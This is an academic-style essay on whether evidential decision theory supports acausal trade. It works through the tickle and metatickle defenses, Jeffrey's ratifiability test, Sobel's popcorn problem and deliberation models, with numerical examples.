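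Some people may be unable to detect their own urges. Lewis accepted that the defense works for fully rational agents, if rationality includes self-knowledge, but he thought a decision theory should also give good advice to those who fall short. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, endorses a reply from Paul Horwich that an act can be irrational because it rests on irrational beliefs and still be the correct act given those beliefs. On this view, if someone gives up gum because of a bad inference about her genes, her inference is at fault, not EDT. The reply is less convincing for a person who has drawn no bad inference and can't tell what is moving her. Ellery Eells, who developed the defense furthest, claimed that a rational agent always has something that will do the screening, even without a felt urge.

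### Why the population's statistics may not be the agent's credences

Even without a tickle, the agent has reason to doubt that the figures of 81% and 20% belong in its calculation. Frequencies in a study can guide the agent's conditional credences only if its act comes about in the same way as the subjects' acts. Price holds that someone who treats her own smoking as a sign of the gene has made "a mistaken probabilistic inference, not a mistaken decision". In the version of the gum case with the urge, nobody in the study had the urge and abstained, so the total for abstainers is no guide to the risk for someone who does both.

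In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed (2014) rests the argument on two premises. One is that the harmful condition affects the choice only through the desires and beliefs the agent has before deciding. The other is that the agent knows those desires and beliefs well enough for its choice to reveal nothing more about them. If both are true, neither option is evidence about the condition, and EDT and CDT agree. The premises are plausible for the medical cases because nearly everything we know about how genes, lesions and drugs affect voluntary behavior suggests that they do so by changing what people want.

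Oesterheld makes a related point with a garden sprinkler. Wet grass is normally evidence of rain. But if you know the sprinkler has been on, the grass would be wet anyway, so it gives you no reason to think it has rained. The people in the gum study presumably didn't know that gum protects against abscesses, so the gene probably worked by making them want gum. A reader of the study who gives up gum after an evidential calculation does so for a different reason. The calculation explains the decision as the sprinkler explains the wet grass, so the decision is little or no evidence that the gene is absent.

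Unlike the urge, which is a step between the gene and the act, the sprinkler is a separate cause that is enough to wet the grass without rain. If it were not enough, wet grass would still be some evidence of rain. Suppose the sprinkler is on but wets the grass only half the time, while rain has a probability of 0.3 and always wets it. Wet grass then raises the probability of rain to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or about 0.46. Similarly, if a calculation only partly explains why someone abstained, the abstention remains weak evidence about the gene.

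The post *What’s Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?* applies this to an agent's motives. Not smoking because you can't stand tobacco is good news about your health, but not smoking because you want to avoid cancer is neutral news, since people with the lesion can have that motive too. An evidential reasoner should therefore leave cancer out of the decision, because abstaining for the sake of good news about your health doesn't give you any.

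All of these arguments assume that the gene or lesion doesn't interfere with the person's reasoning. A critic can stipulate that it does. Perhaps the gene makes people likely to accept any argument for chewing gum. Horwich conceded that it is easy to construct such examples, in which nothing screens off the gene from the choice, but he thought them as unrealistic as Newcomb's problem and denied that our intuitions about them have much authority. This seems right. It is obvious that a person should chew protective gum when the gene works through an ordinary craving, but much less obvious when it works through her whole deliberation, so the second kind of case loses most of its force as a counterexample.

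### The same defense in an acausal deal

The tickle defense works well in the medical cases, but the running deal can have the same causal structure. Suppose the partners either both have a certain reasoning style or both lack it, with equal probability. Each complies with probability 0.9 if they have the style and 0.1 if they lack it, independently of the other in either case. The style is a common cause of the two choices, playing the same role as the gene in the medical cases.

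An agent that doesn't know which style it has can learn about it from its own choice. Given that it complies, the style is present with probability 0.9. Given that it refuses, the probability is 0.1. The partner's chances of complying are therefore

r = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

s = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

The gap is 0.64, far more than the 0.1 the deal requires, so EDT recommends complying. But if the agent knows its style, its choice provides no further evidence about the partner, and the gap falls to zero.

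| What the agent knows | r | s | V(comply) | V(refuse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its style | 0.82 | 0.18 | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| The style is present | 0.9 | 0.9 | 8 | 9 |
| The style is absent | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

An agent that examines itself and learns its own style refuses, whichever style it finds. If both partners examine themselves and reason this way, both refuse and lose the gains from the deal. The credence of 0.9 in the partner's compliance would then be too high, but refusing would still be better with the corrected credence. The postal worker's forecasts have a similar effect, except that here the damaging information is about the agent itself.

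Scott Buresh reasoned much like this in Hofstadter's experiment, with his own inclination to cooperate as the tickle.

Partial self-knowledge usually leaves the agent's choice as evidence about its style. Suppose the agent remembers some of its past choices and is 90% sure, before deciding, that the style is present. If it complies, it becomes about 99% sure. If it refuses, which someone with the style rarely does, its credence falls to 50%. This gives r = 0.89 and s = 0.5, a gap of 0.39, and EDT still recommends complying. The gap drops below 0.1 only when the agent is more than about 98.4% sure which style it has. The woman with the urge to chew was also only 90% sure that she had the gene, but her choice gave her no further evidence about it, because the gene affected her choice only through the urge, which she already knew she had. The agent's memories are evidence of its style, but the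 style does not affect its choice through them. The choice stops being evidence about the style only if the agent already knows its style for certain or knows the inclination through which the style affects the choice.

Defenders of evidential trade face a dilemma, because without the tickle defense or something like it, EDT seems to recommend giving up protective gum, but with the defense, it seems to recommend that self-aware agents refuse acausal deals. Eells argued that the defense leads EDT to recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky notes that most decision theorists then thought two-boxing was rational, so they counted this in the defense's favor. He wants a theory that recommends chewing the gum and taking only one box, and he points out that anyone who uses the tickle defense in one case but not the other has to explain why.

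One difference he finds between the two cases is whether committing in advance would help. A follower of CDT who could bind himself before the predictor examined him would commit to taking one box, because the commitment would cause the predictor to put the million in it. He would have no reason to commit to avoiding gum, because that can't change his genes. But by this standard an acausal deal is like the gum case, since no commitment the agent makes, however early, can influence a partner who is out of reach.

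Price suggests a different test, which is to let chance determine which agents follow the evidential policy and see whether those agents do better. They do better in Newcomb's problem, if the predictor can still foresee what they will choose, but not in the gum case. People who abstain by lot carry the gene as often as people who chew by lot, and 55% of them die, compared with 48.5% of the chewers. The deal based on a shared style again resembles the gum case. If a lottery decides whether an agent complies, half of the partners comply whether or not the agent does, so agents who comply average 4 and agents who refuse average 5. Complying would do better only if a single draw settled what both partners did.

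The reasons for the choice offer a more promising difference. In the gum case, the calculation that explains the agent's decision has no connection with its genes. In a deal between similar reasoners, the partner may be carrying out the same calculation. *What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?* argues that an agent can't appeal to its motives to justify defecting against a copy, because the copy decides for the same reasons, whatever they are. Oesterheld likewise holds that the link between similar reasoners is logical, while the link between a gene and a choice is causal. If so, it was a mistake to assume that such partners choose independently once their shared style is fixed.

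## The metatickle argument from knowledge of one's own beliefs and desires

Eells thought that the argument did not need a felt urge, because an agent's knowledge of its own beliefs and desires would make its act just as uninformative. A metatickle is a proposition that describes those beliefs and desires. In work published in 1981 and 1982, Eells argued that once a rational agent knows its metatickle, its act gives it no further evidence about anything the act does not influence. If he was right, such an agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem under EDT as well as under CDT. It also refuses the deal in the running example, however much its partner resembles it.

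Huttegger illustrates an ordinary tickle with a Newcomb player whose little finger tickles when and only when the million is in the box. Real players can't count on having such a sign, but everyone who deliberates has beliefs and desires, and a reflective person can often identify them.

### Eells's premises

The argument has four premises.

1. The act and the state are correlated because a common cause influences both.
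2. The common cause influences a rational agent's choice only by giving the agent beliefs and desires that make the act look best.
3. The agent knows what its relevant beliefs and desires are.
4. The agent believes that the first two premises are true of its own case.

Most of the controversy concerns the second premise. Eells assumed that a common cause produces a rational person's act "by causing him to have such beliefs and desires" that the act comes out best when he evaluates his options rationally. On this view, a gene can lead a rational person to chew gum only by producing a taste for gum or a belief that favors chewing it.

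The fourth premise is needed because EDT uses the agent's own credences. If a woman wrongly believed that the gene acted directly on her jaw muscles, she would still take her chewing as evidence of the gene.

Let C be the common cause and R the metatickle. For an agent who knows R, the probability of the state S given the act A is

P(S|A,R) = P(S|A,C,R) · P(C|A,R) + P(S|A,not-C,R) · P(not-C|A,R)

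The act does not influence S, so once we know whether C is present, the act makes no difference to the probability of S. C affects the act only through R, which the agent already knows, so the act makes no difference to the probability of C either. We can therefore remove A from every term on the right, which leaves P(S|R). The same reasoning applies to the alternative act, so r and s are equal.

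In the running deal, suppose that some feature of an agent's origins tends to make it believe that distant reasoners think alike. The two partners either both have the feature or both lack it, with equal probability. Each partner forms the belief independently, with probability 0.9 if it has the feature and 0.1 if it doesn't. So far, agents with the belief have complied and the rest have refused, so an observer who learns only what the agent did can infer whether it has the belief. For this observer, the partner complies with probability 0.82 if the agent complies and 0.18 if it refuses, the same figures as for the shared reasoning style.

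The observer therefore sees a gap of 0.64. But an agent who knows that it has the belief assigns 0.82 to the partner's compliance before it acts, and on Eells's premises it keeps that credence whichever act it considers. Complying has an expected value of 7.2 and refusing 8.2, so under EDT the agent should refuse. The agent can reach this conclusion while still unsure whether it has the feature, because it only needs to know that it has the belief through which the feature would influence its choice.

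In 1982, Eells also assumed that the common cause forms a "conjunctive fork" with its effects, meaning that the effects are independent of each other both when the cause is known to be present and when it is known to be absent. *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, by Eells and Sober, defends EDT without this assumption. The assumption does seem unnecessary, because if only the agent's beliefs and desires connect its act with the partner's, knowing them is enough to screen off one act from the other, whatever the earlier causes were like.

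### What the premises mean for a distant partner

Two prisoners may be similar because they had the same upbringing, but agents in separate universes have no shared past. Their similarity could come from separate but similar causes, such as natural selection favoring the same habits of thought in both universes, or from coincidence. In either case, the first premise is false of these agents.

Huttegger considers a common cause a plausible explanation of why the agents choose alike, but thinks the metatickle argument works without one. Suppose two unconnected agents choose alike only because they happen to have the same beliefs and desires. An agent who already knows its own beliefs and desires can't learn anything more about its partner by acting, so the case for acausal trade still fails.

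The second premise requires that the partners choose alike only because of what they believe and want. In ECL, however, the agents want different things. The suffering reducer and the art lover are supposed to share a way of getting from values to choices.

A defender of Eells could count this shared way of choosing as a belief, such as the belief that EDT is correct. The agent can easily know that it holds this belief, but it may not yet have worked out what EDT recommends in a complicated case. A partner who holds the same belief will probably reach the same answer, so the agent's act would then still give it new evidence about the partner's choice.

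The third premise requires the agent to know how much it cares about events it will never observe and how likely it thinks the partner is to comply. Few people have settled views on either. The fourth premise requires the agent to be confident that nothing except beliefs and desires links the two choices.

### Agents who do not know their own minds

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter criticized the original tickle defense in *Where the Tickle defence goes wrong* (1983). Jackson added a postscript on metatickles when the paper was reprinted in 1985, and Eells replied in the same volume. Huttegger also names Lewis, Horwich, Teddy Seidenfeld, James Joyce and Ahmed among those who have discussed the argument's gaps and idealizations.

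Lewis objects to the third premise on the grounds that a decision theory should also give good advice to people who lack self-knowledge. Someone who can't tell whether she craves gum still has to decide whether to chew it. If EDT recommends that she give up something that would protect her, it doesn't help her that a more self-aware person would get better advice.

In passages quoted in Sobel's *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986), Eells claims that EDT gives correct prescriptions to a decision maker who monitors the relevant aspects of her deliberation, but he grants that a decision theory should ideally apply to less sophisticated agents too. His argument therefore shows at most that EDT and CDT agree for people who meet that demanding standard.

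How demanding the standard is depends partly on which beliefs and desires the agent has to know. Huttegger complains that Eells's basic argument leaves open whether these are the ones the agent starts with or ones it acquires while deliberating. Jeffrey thought the final ones matter, which is the idea behind his test, in which the agent supposes it has already decided. Skyrms modeled how an agent might arrive at them and found that the process doesn't reliably make EDT and CDT agree.

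Isaacs and Levinstein, in *Decision Theory Without Luminosity*, deny that anyone fully knows their own beliefs and desires. Nobody can feel the difference between a credence of 0.523924357 and one of 0.523924358. People are also wrong about larger matters, such as whether they want to lose weight more than they want another cookie.

Isaacs and Levinstein propose changing the theory rather than asking agents to know themselves better. In their example, Jane has credence 1/2 in rain but is only 50% sure that this is her credence. Someone offers her a bet that pays $2 if her credence is not 1/2 and costs her $1 if it is. By her own credences she expects to gain 50 cents, so she should accept according to ordinary expected utility theory. But anyone with her credences is bound to lose. A "self-confident" theory evaluates her options using her credences conditional on the beliefs, desires and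 options she actually has, even if she does not know what they are. On this theory, she should decline.

The self-confident version of EDT can screen off an act even when the agent has no self-knowledge. In another example, Susan knows that she would enjoy a cigarette of any brand. She also thinks that people who prefer one of two brands are especially likely to have a dangerous condition. She isn't sure which brand she prefers, or which preference she regards as the bad sign, so accepting a Camel would give her evidence about her health. Given her credences and utilities, she should not smoke under ordinary EDT, but she should under self-confident EDT. She can work out the latter by considering each possibility in turn, because once her preferences are taken as given, whatever they are, smoking is no further evidence about them.

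An agent in the running deal could reason the same way. Either it believes that distant reasoners think alike or it doesn't, and in each case refusing is better by 1. Under self-confident EDT, the agent should therefore refuse even if it doesn't know whether it believes this.

An agent that follows ordinary EDT has a reason to resist this. While it doesn't know which belief it has, it expects 7.2 from complying. If it switches to the self-confident theory, it will refuse regardless of what it believes. With an equal chance of having the belief or not, it then expects 0.5 × 8.2 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 5, even assuming that its partner doesn't switch too. It would therefore give up as much as 2.2 units to keep deciding without knowing which belief it has.

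Isaacs and Levinstein accept that followers of EDT will sometimes pay to avoid information. They think this counts against EDT, since conditioning on a truth can be expected to make credences more accurate, and more accurate credences can't be worse guides to action. A committed evidentialist will deny the last step, because in this deal the less informed agent expects to do better. But a deal that depends on ignorance is unstable, because agents will comply only until they think carefully about why they are inclined to.

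### Slips between choosing and acting

EDT evaluates acts, while Eells's second premise is about choices, and an agent can choose one act but perform another. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, uses this possibility against Eells, with a version of the prisoner's dilemma suggested by Bas van Fraassen. Each prisoner thinks that he might fail to carry out his decision, and that whatever makes him slip is likely to make the other prisoner slip in the same way.

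Suppose that both partners in the running deal have decided to refuse. Each has a 1% chance of complying by accident, and if one slips, the other does too with probability 0.9. Then

r = 0.9

s = (0.01 − 0.009) / 0.99 ≈ 0.001

V(comply) is 8, while V(refuse) is about 0.01. EDT therefore favors complying, even though the agent knows all its beliefs and desires and has decided to refuse. Those beliefs and desires do not cause the slips, so knowing them cannot screen the slips off.

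Eells and Sober had already argued in 1986 that an agent who sees its problem as one for rational decision should believe that its slips are random with respect to the outcome. If it thinks its act will match the partner's however its deliberation turns out, there is little point in deliberating. They added that EDT goes wrong only to the extent that the situation is unsuited to rational choice.

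Armendt answers that slips can be correlated without making deliberation pointless. This seems right, since each agent in the example above does what it decides 99% of the time. That is surely enough control for a decision theory to apply, yet EDT and CDT still disagree.

Correlated slips do little to support acausal trade, however. Sobel doubts that they are plausible even between two prisoners. A stroke might stop one prisoner from carrying out a decision, but it would be strange to think that the other would have one at the same moment. It would be stranger still to think this of an agent in another universe. Even if slips were correlated, they would give an agent evidence that its partner had complied only if the agent itself complied by accident, and it can't slip on purpose.

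### Causes that shape the reasoning itself

A predictor could also track something about the agent that the agent's beliefs and desires don't determine. Huttegger, explaining why a common cause is plausible in Newcomb's problem, suggests that something in the agent's "cognitive system or decision making faculty" must allow the predictor to forecast the choice. If it is the decision-making faculty, two players with the same beliefs and desires could choose differently, and a good predictor would foresee the difference. An agent's choice could then still be evidence about the prediction, even if the agent knew its own beliefs and desires.

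Ahmed accepts the premise about beliefs and desires in the medical cases, but thinks that a prisoner's dilemma between similar people may be different. Alice might suppose that Bob resembles her only in his first inclination, in which case the tickle defense applies. But she might also suppose that he resembles her in how he reasons or carries out his decisions. She need not be right, as long as the supposition is realistic. With Lewis's thousand and million at stake, even a slight resemblance is enough. People tend to treat their own choices as a guide to what others choose. Psychologists call this the "false consensus effect", and Ahmed argues that it need not be irrational.

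In the deal based on a shared reasoning style, the style might be a way of weighing considerations, in which case two agents with identical beliefs and desires can differ in it. An agent who knows its beliefs and desires but not its style would then still face a gap of 0.64, and according to EDT, it should comply.

Eells can reply that a rational agent knows more than this. In Armendt's statement of the argument, the agent's choice depends on its beliefs, desires and rational deliberation, and the agent is aware of all three. The agent would then know its own style too. Eells can add that rational agents don't differ in how they deliberate, so no common cause could make them differ in that respect while leaving them rational.

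But an agent can't be fully aware of its deliberation until it has finished. Before then, it may not know what its reasoning will recommend, even if every rational agent deliberates in the same way. If its partner reasons as it does, the result will be evidence about what both will do. Afterwards, the agent may be certain what it will do, which makes it hard to say what probabilities conditional on the act it decided against would mean.

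The agent doesn't have to be convinced that such a link exists. Suppose its credence is p that the partners are alike partly in their reasoning. If they are, the gap is g, and if not, it is zero. As long as the agent's act is not evidence about which is true, the overall gap is p × g. In the running deal, where g is 0.64, complying is better if p is above about 0.16.

In Newcomb's problem, the threshold is far lower, because the gap only has to exceed 0.001. If the predictor is 90% accurate when it tracks the player's reasoning, g is 0.8, and a credence above 1/800 that it does so is enough to favor taking one box. The fourth premise therefore has to require near-certainty that the link runs only through beliefs and desires if EDT is to recommend taking both boxes. It is hard to see how a player could justify being that sure about a predictor whose methods nobody has explained.

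### The popcorn problem

Sobel grants, for the sake of argument, that Eells's kind of deliberation always makes acts and states independent, but argues that EDT can still give the wrong advice. In his example, a moviegoer wants popcorn but has decided not to go to the lobby because she is nearly sure the vendor has sold out. She also thinks the screen flashes a subliminal message when, and only when, there is popcorn, and that she will probably go if and only if the message affects her. Going would therefore be strong evidence that there is popcorn.

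Suppose going is worth 10 if there is popcorn and −10 if there isn't, and staying is worth −2 if there is popcorn and 0 if there isn't. Her credence that there is popcorn is 0.05, but it is 0.95 given that she goes and 0.01 given that she stays.

| | CDT's value | EDT's value |
|---|---|---|
| Go | −9 | 9 |
| Stay | −0.1 | −0.02 |

A moviegoer who follows EDT finds that going has the higher value and concludes that she will go. This makes her confident that there is popcorn. When she recalculates with her new credences, going looks just as good, so she becomes more confident still. Eventually she is so convinced that going would give her no further evidence, and both theories recommend it given her new credences. But she has learned nothing about the vendor since she judged that the popcorn had probably sold out. Sobel thinks staying was the rational choice all along.

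Sobel's later paper, *Defenses and conservative revisions of evidential decision theories* (1988), maintains that even ideal followers of EDT and CDT would act differently in some problems of this kind. They would also hope for different things in some cases where they have no choice to make.

The example depends on neither act dominating. In the running deal, by contrast, refusing is better by 1 whatever credence the agent has about its partner, so an agent whose act is no longer evidence about the partner will refuse, however optimistic it has become.

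A small change to the payoffs makes the deal more like the popcorn case. Suppose an agent who refuses while its partner complies gets 8 instead of 10, perhaps because some of the partner's contribution is useless without the agent's own. Complying then has the higher causal expected utility if the partner complies with probability above 0.5. An agent who starts with a credence of 0.05 that the partner will comply would refuse under CDT. If its credence conditional on its own compliance is 0.82, EDT recommends complying, and the agent may become confident that the partner will comply too. It then has no reason to change its mind, even when its act gives it no further evidence.

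The moviegoer's optimism is unfounded because her reasoning has nothing to do with the vendor's supplies, but the agent's could be justified, since a partner who reasons as it does will also end up complying. The metatickle argument therefore rules out only those deals between distant evidential reasoners in which refusing is better whatever the partner does.

### Whether an evidentialist should welcome the argument

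According to Huttegger, evidentialists have to choose between defending one-boxing and making room for causal considerations within EDT. Eells, Jeffrey and Skyrms chose the latter. Eells would welcome it if the metatickle argument led a self-aware follower of EDT to take both boxes and defect against a twin. Someone who thinks it is a mistake to comply with acausal deals would not mind losing the gains from them. Armendt presents the argument as a charge that CDT is superfluous, since EDT would give correct advice without a special rule about causes.

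Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, list Spohn, Ahmed, Horwich and Terence Horgan among the defenders of one-boxing. Horgan's 1981 defense appeals to conditionals such as "if I were to take one box, the predictor would have foreseen it". Anyone who defends one-boxing or hopes to cooperate with distant partners needs to answer any argument that EDT leads to two-boxing.

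These evidentialists must reject the second premise, that whatever links the two choices affects the agent only through its beliefs and desires. They can consistently accept it for genes and lesions, as Ahmed does. For a predictor or a similar partner, they need to hold that the link also runs through the agent's reasoning, and that the agent does not know the outcome of that reasoning until it has chosen.

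## Ratifiability, or judging an act on the supposition that it has been decided on

Even if two partners reason alike, their reasoning affects what they do only through their decisions. An agent that already knew its own decision might therefore learn nothing more about its partner by acting on it. Jeffrey built a test on this idea. The test only requires an agent to suppose that it has made a certain decision, whatever led to it, whereas Eells's argument requires the agent to know its beliefs and desires.

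Jeffrey defended ratifiability in a 1981 article and gave it a section in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983). He called an act ratifiable if no alternative has a higher expected utility "on the hypothesis that that option will finally be chosen". Sobel quotes his statement of the rule: "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen." Jeffrey's reason was that people act on the beliefs and desires they have at the end of deliberation, not on those they started with.

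### Deciding and performing

Let A* be the decision to do A. In Sobel's notation, slightly adapted, A is ratifiable if, for every alternative B,

V(A|A*) ≥ V(B|A*)

where V(B|A*) = Σ P(S|B,A*) · u(B,S). This is the expected utility of doing B after finally deciding on A.

The expected utility of doing B, given a decision to do A, is defined only if the agent assigns some probability, however small, to deciding on A and then doing B. If deciding on A were the same as doing A, the agent would have to suppose that it does both A and B. This has probability zero, so the conditional probabilities would be undefined.

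In Jeffrey's examples of slips, a stroke keeps a prisoner from confessing after he has decided to, or someone secretly gives him a truth drug that makes him confess after he has decided not to. Changing his mind does not count as a slip, because the test concerns his final decision.

Sobel describes the test as a revision of evidential decision theory, whereas Eells was defending the theory as it stood. An agent who follows the revised theory makes a ratifiable decision instead of maximizing V. The revision appealed to Jeffrey because it does not mention causes, although it requires decisions to be events that are distinct from acts and come before them.

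### Only refusal is ratifiable in the running deal

Suppose again that the partners share a reasoning style, so that the partner complies with probability 0.82 if the agent complies and 0.18 if it refuses. Suppose also that the agent almost always does what it decides to do, and that its rare slips are unrelated to the partner. Its decision then screens off its performance from the partner's choice. Once the agent supposes that it has decided to comply, its credence that the partner will comply is 0.82, whether it then complies or refuses.

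| What the agent supposes | V(comply) | V(refuse) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its decision | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| It has decided to comply | 7.2 | 8.2 |
| It has decided to refuse | 0.8 | 1.8 |

Refusing is better by 1 on either supposition, so it is the only ratifiable act. As in CDT's calculation, the particular probabilities don't matter.

Jeffrey reached the same result for two prisoners who are nearly certain to act alike. Each prisoner's payoff is the negative of his prison term: −4 if both confess, −1 if neither does, 0 if he alone confesses, and −10 if only the other does. Silence has the higher V, at about −1 against −4 for confessing. But a prisoner who supposes he has decided to confess is nearly sure the other will confess too, so he expects −4 from confessing and −10 from silence. If he supposes he has decided on silence, he expects 0 from confessing and −1 from silence. Confessing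 is therefore the only ratifiable act.

An evidentialist can accept all of these figures and still comply. Before the agent decides, its decision is evidence about the partner. Deciding to comply is worth 7.2 and deciding to refuse is worth 1.8, but the test never compares the two. Jeffrey's point about final beliefs doesn't settle the matter, because those beliefs depend on what the agent decides. If it decides to comply, it will have good reason to be optimistic about its partner.

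The agent also cannot aim for the 8.2 in the table, which is what it would expect if it finally decided to comply and then refused by accident. If it planned to decide on compliance and switch at the last moment, its final decision would be to refuse, and a partner who reasons similarly would probably have switched too. A defender of CDT can answer that the 8.2 is meant only to show how much better refusing would be with the partner's choice held fixed. That describes the comparison fairly, but the two sides disagree about whether to hold that choice fixed.

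### Van Fraassen's prisoners

The test can favor compliance if the partners' slips are correlated, as in van Fraassen's case, which Armendt used against Eells. Jeffrey had already reported the case as a problem for his own test, because the prisoners' performances remain correlated even given each prisoner's decision.

The figures given earlier for this case covered two partners who had both decided to refuse. Suppose now that the partners are so alike that they always reach the same decision, and that both have decided to comply. As before, each has a 1% chance of slipping, and if one slips, the other does too with probability 0.9. The chance that neither slips is then 0.989, so

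P(partner complies | agent complies, decided to comply) = 0.989/0.99 ≈ 0.999

P(partner complies | agent refuses, decided to comply) = 0.1

| What both have decided | V(comply) | V(refuse) |
|---|---|---|
| To comply | 8.99 | 1 |
| To refuse | 8 | 0.01 |

Complying is better on either supposition, so it is now the only ratifiable act. The slips don't have to match this closely for complying to be ratifiable. With a slip rate of 1%, it is enough that the partner has at least about an 11% chance of slipping when the agent slips. In general, complying is ratifiable when the evidential gap that remains after a decision to comply is at least 0.1, and refusing is ratifiable when the gap that remains after a decision to refuse is at most 0.1.

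Jeffrey was sure that confessing was still the right choice for van Fraassen's prisoners, so he regarded the case as a failure of his test. Someone who favors acausal trade might welcome the result, but it would support very few trades. Sobel points out that the shared influences can't work by changing the prisoners' minds, since the test takes their final decisions as given. This excludes a tendency to have the same second thoughts, which is what similar partners are most likely to share. It leaves only accidents, and distant partners have no reason to share those. Sobel thinks the case still counts against Jeffrey's test, because a correct rule should give the right answer in any possible case, however implausible.

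The case also depends on agents not being fully in control of what they do. Huttegger, who develops his own models of deliberation, concludes that EDT and CDT conflict only when an agent expects not to be fully effective.

### A causal version of the test

Jeffrey never defined ratifiability formally. Halpern's *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts* (2018) uses a definition from William Harper that does not separate decisions from performances. Skyrms's *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (1990) argues that an equivalent definition is the only one that makes sense in a framework that has acts and states but no separate decisions. To apply either definition, the agent supposes that it performs an act, adopts the credences it would then have about its partner, and uses them to compare the causal expected utilities of all its options.

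In the running deal, the agent's credence that its partner complies is r if the agent supposes that it complies itself, and s if it supposes that it refuses. Refusing is better by 1 whichever credence is held fixed, so it is the only ratifiable act. This is true even for van Fraassen's prisoners, because the comparison no longer depends on the correlation between their slips.

This version gives the answer Jeffrey wanted, but the agent must first judge which facts their act can't influence. Skyrms observes that once an agent has made that judgment, the simplest way to find the right act is to maximize causal expected utility directly. The definition therefore gives evidentialists no independent reason to refuse, since they already know that refusing is better if the partner's choice is held fixed.

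Skyrms finds a role for ratifiability in game theory. Robert Aumann relied on the same idea, without isolating it, when he argued in 1987 that players with common knowledge of one another's rationality are in a correlated equilibrium. Harper's definition holds a player's belief about the other player fixed while she compares acts, as Aumann's equilibrium does and Spohn's dependency equilibrium does not. It therefore rules out mutual compliance.

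Skyrms also has a result about agents who know that they will maximize causal expected utility. In a Newcomb problem with a predictor who is certain to be right, taking both boxes is the only ratifiable act, so such an agent is sure from the start that it will take both. Its credences conditional on taking one box are then undefined, and EDT cannot recommend one-boxing. Likewise, an agent who is equally sure that it will refuse the running deal has no evidential gap to consider. But that certainty comes from the agent's knowledge that it chooses as CDT recommends, which a committed evidentialist lacks.

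### Sobel's popcorn objection

Sobel thinks his popcorn problem is a more decisive objection to Jeffrey's test than van Fraassen's case is. In it, a moviegoer is nearly sure that there is no popcorn, and she would take going to the lobby as a sign that a subliminal message had flashed on the screen.

If she has decided to go, she is nearly sure that there is popcorn. Something such as a stroke might still stop her on the way, but that would have nothing to do with whether the vendor has popcorn. With the payoffs used earlier and a credence of 0.95 in popcorn, going is worth 9 and staying is worth −1.9.

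Now suppose she has decided to stay. If she found herself going anyway, she would take it as a sign that the message had overridden her decision, so her credence in popcorn would be 0.95 if she went and 0.01 if she stayed. Going is worth 9 and staying is worth −0.02. Going is therefore the only ratifiable act, even though she is currently nearly sure that she would find no popcorn. The test fails here on natural assumptions about how decisions can fail to be carried out, without assuming that two people have matching accidents.

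A similar asymmetry could arise in an acausal deal. Suppose both partners have an ingrained habit of cooperating that occasionally overrides a decision to refuse, while slips from a decision to comply are random. If the agent has decided to comply, the act it then performs is no further evidence about the partner, so refusing is worth 8.2 and complying 7.2. If it has decided to refuse, complying would reveal the habit. If this raised its credence in the partner's compliance from 0.18 to 0.5, complying would be worth 4 and refusing 1.8. Whichever act the agent decides on, it would prefer the other, so neither is ratifiable.

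Under Harper's definition, some other problems also have no ratifiable act. In an example of Halpern's, an extremely accurate predictor puts $1,000 in either a red box or a blue box, whichever it expects the agent not to choose. An agent who supposes it takes the red box would rather have the blue one, and vice versa. Halpern proves that a ratifiable act always exists if agents can randomize without losing utility and if randomizing itself gives no evidence about the state. In this example, the agent would choose each box with probability 1/2. Harper was content to make no recommendation in cases with no ratifiable act, since he considered them pathological. Halpern disagrees, because randomizing takes mental effort and could reasonably reduce the agent's utility. He thinks an agent should do what CDT recommends even if it will regret the choice afterward.

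A decision can also have more than one ratifiable act. Consider the modified deal in which an agent who refuses while its partner complies gets 8 instead of 10. If slips are still assumed to be rare and unrelated to the partner, an agent who has decided to comply expects 7.2 from complying and 6.56 from refusing. An agent who has decided to refuse expects 0.8 from complying and 1.44 from refusing. Both acts are therefore ratifiable. According to the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, a popular response to problem cases in the early 1980s was to add ratifiability to CDT as a constraint. On one version, the agent takes the ratifiable act with the highest expected utility. An evidentialist using this rule with V as the measure would comply, since before any decision complying is worth 7.2 and refusing 1.44. The test therefore does not rule out complying in deals where it is the better reply to a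 partner who complies.

### Jeffrey's later view

Jeffrey had lost confidence in the test by the time the second edition appeared. He wrote that it gave the right solutions in many "(alas! not all)" of the troublesome cases, and Sobel suspects that he added the aside at the last minute. In his later chapter, *Decision*, Jeffrey says that the test "proved to break down in certain cases". He had recast it in work published in 1988 and 1993, but the chapter instead questions whether Newcomb problems are decision problems at all.

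Jeffrey applies this to two prisoners, Alma and Boris, who think alike. If some shared characteristic settles how likely each is to confess, Jeffrey thinks Alma has to find out which way that characteristic is moving her, and does not really have to make up her mind. He expressly does not conclude that she should confess, which is what CDT would recommend. On this view, an agent facing an acausal deal with a similar reasoner would be mistaken to think it is choosing between complying and refusing.

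Jeffrey concedes that ordinary deliberation may also be a matter of discovering what one is already committed to. But he thinks that in ordinary problems this commitment affects the outcome only through the act, whereas in Newcomb problems it affects the outcome separately. This difference concerns what causes the outcome and doesn't change how the choice seems to the person facing it. Alma still has to confess or keep silent, and she can still ask which would be better.

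## Models of deliberation in which the correlation fades

Jeffrey and Eells both relied on what an agent knows at the end of deliberation, but neither said much at first about how the agent reaches that point. In the 1980s, Skyrms began to model deliberation as a process in which an agent learns from its own changing inclinations. With such models, one can ask whether an agent that starts with a good evidential reason to comply still has it after deliberating.

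### Learning from one's own inclinations

Suppose the agent in the running deal is unsure what it will do, and let x be its credence that it will refuse. Let r, its credence that the partner complies given that the agent complies, be 0.9, and let s, its credence that the partner complies given that the agent refuses, be 0.1. Its overall credence that the partner will comply is then 0.9(1 − x) + 0.1x, which rises from 0.5 when x is 0.5 to 0.82 when x is 0.1. An agent that notices itself leaning toward compliance therefore becomes more confident that its partner will comply.

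Huttegger describes how this can become a loop. The agent's new credences about the partner may change the expected utilities of its acts. Because the agent expects to choose the act with the highest expected utility, any such change is evidence about what it will do. It revises x accordingly and repeats the process until there is nothing more to learn.

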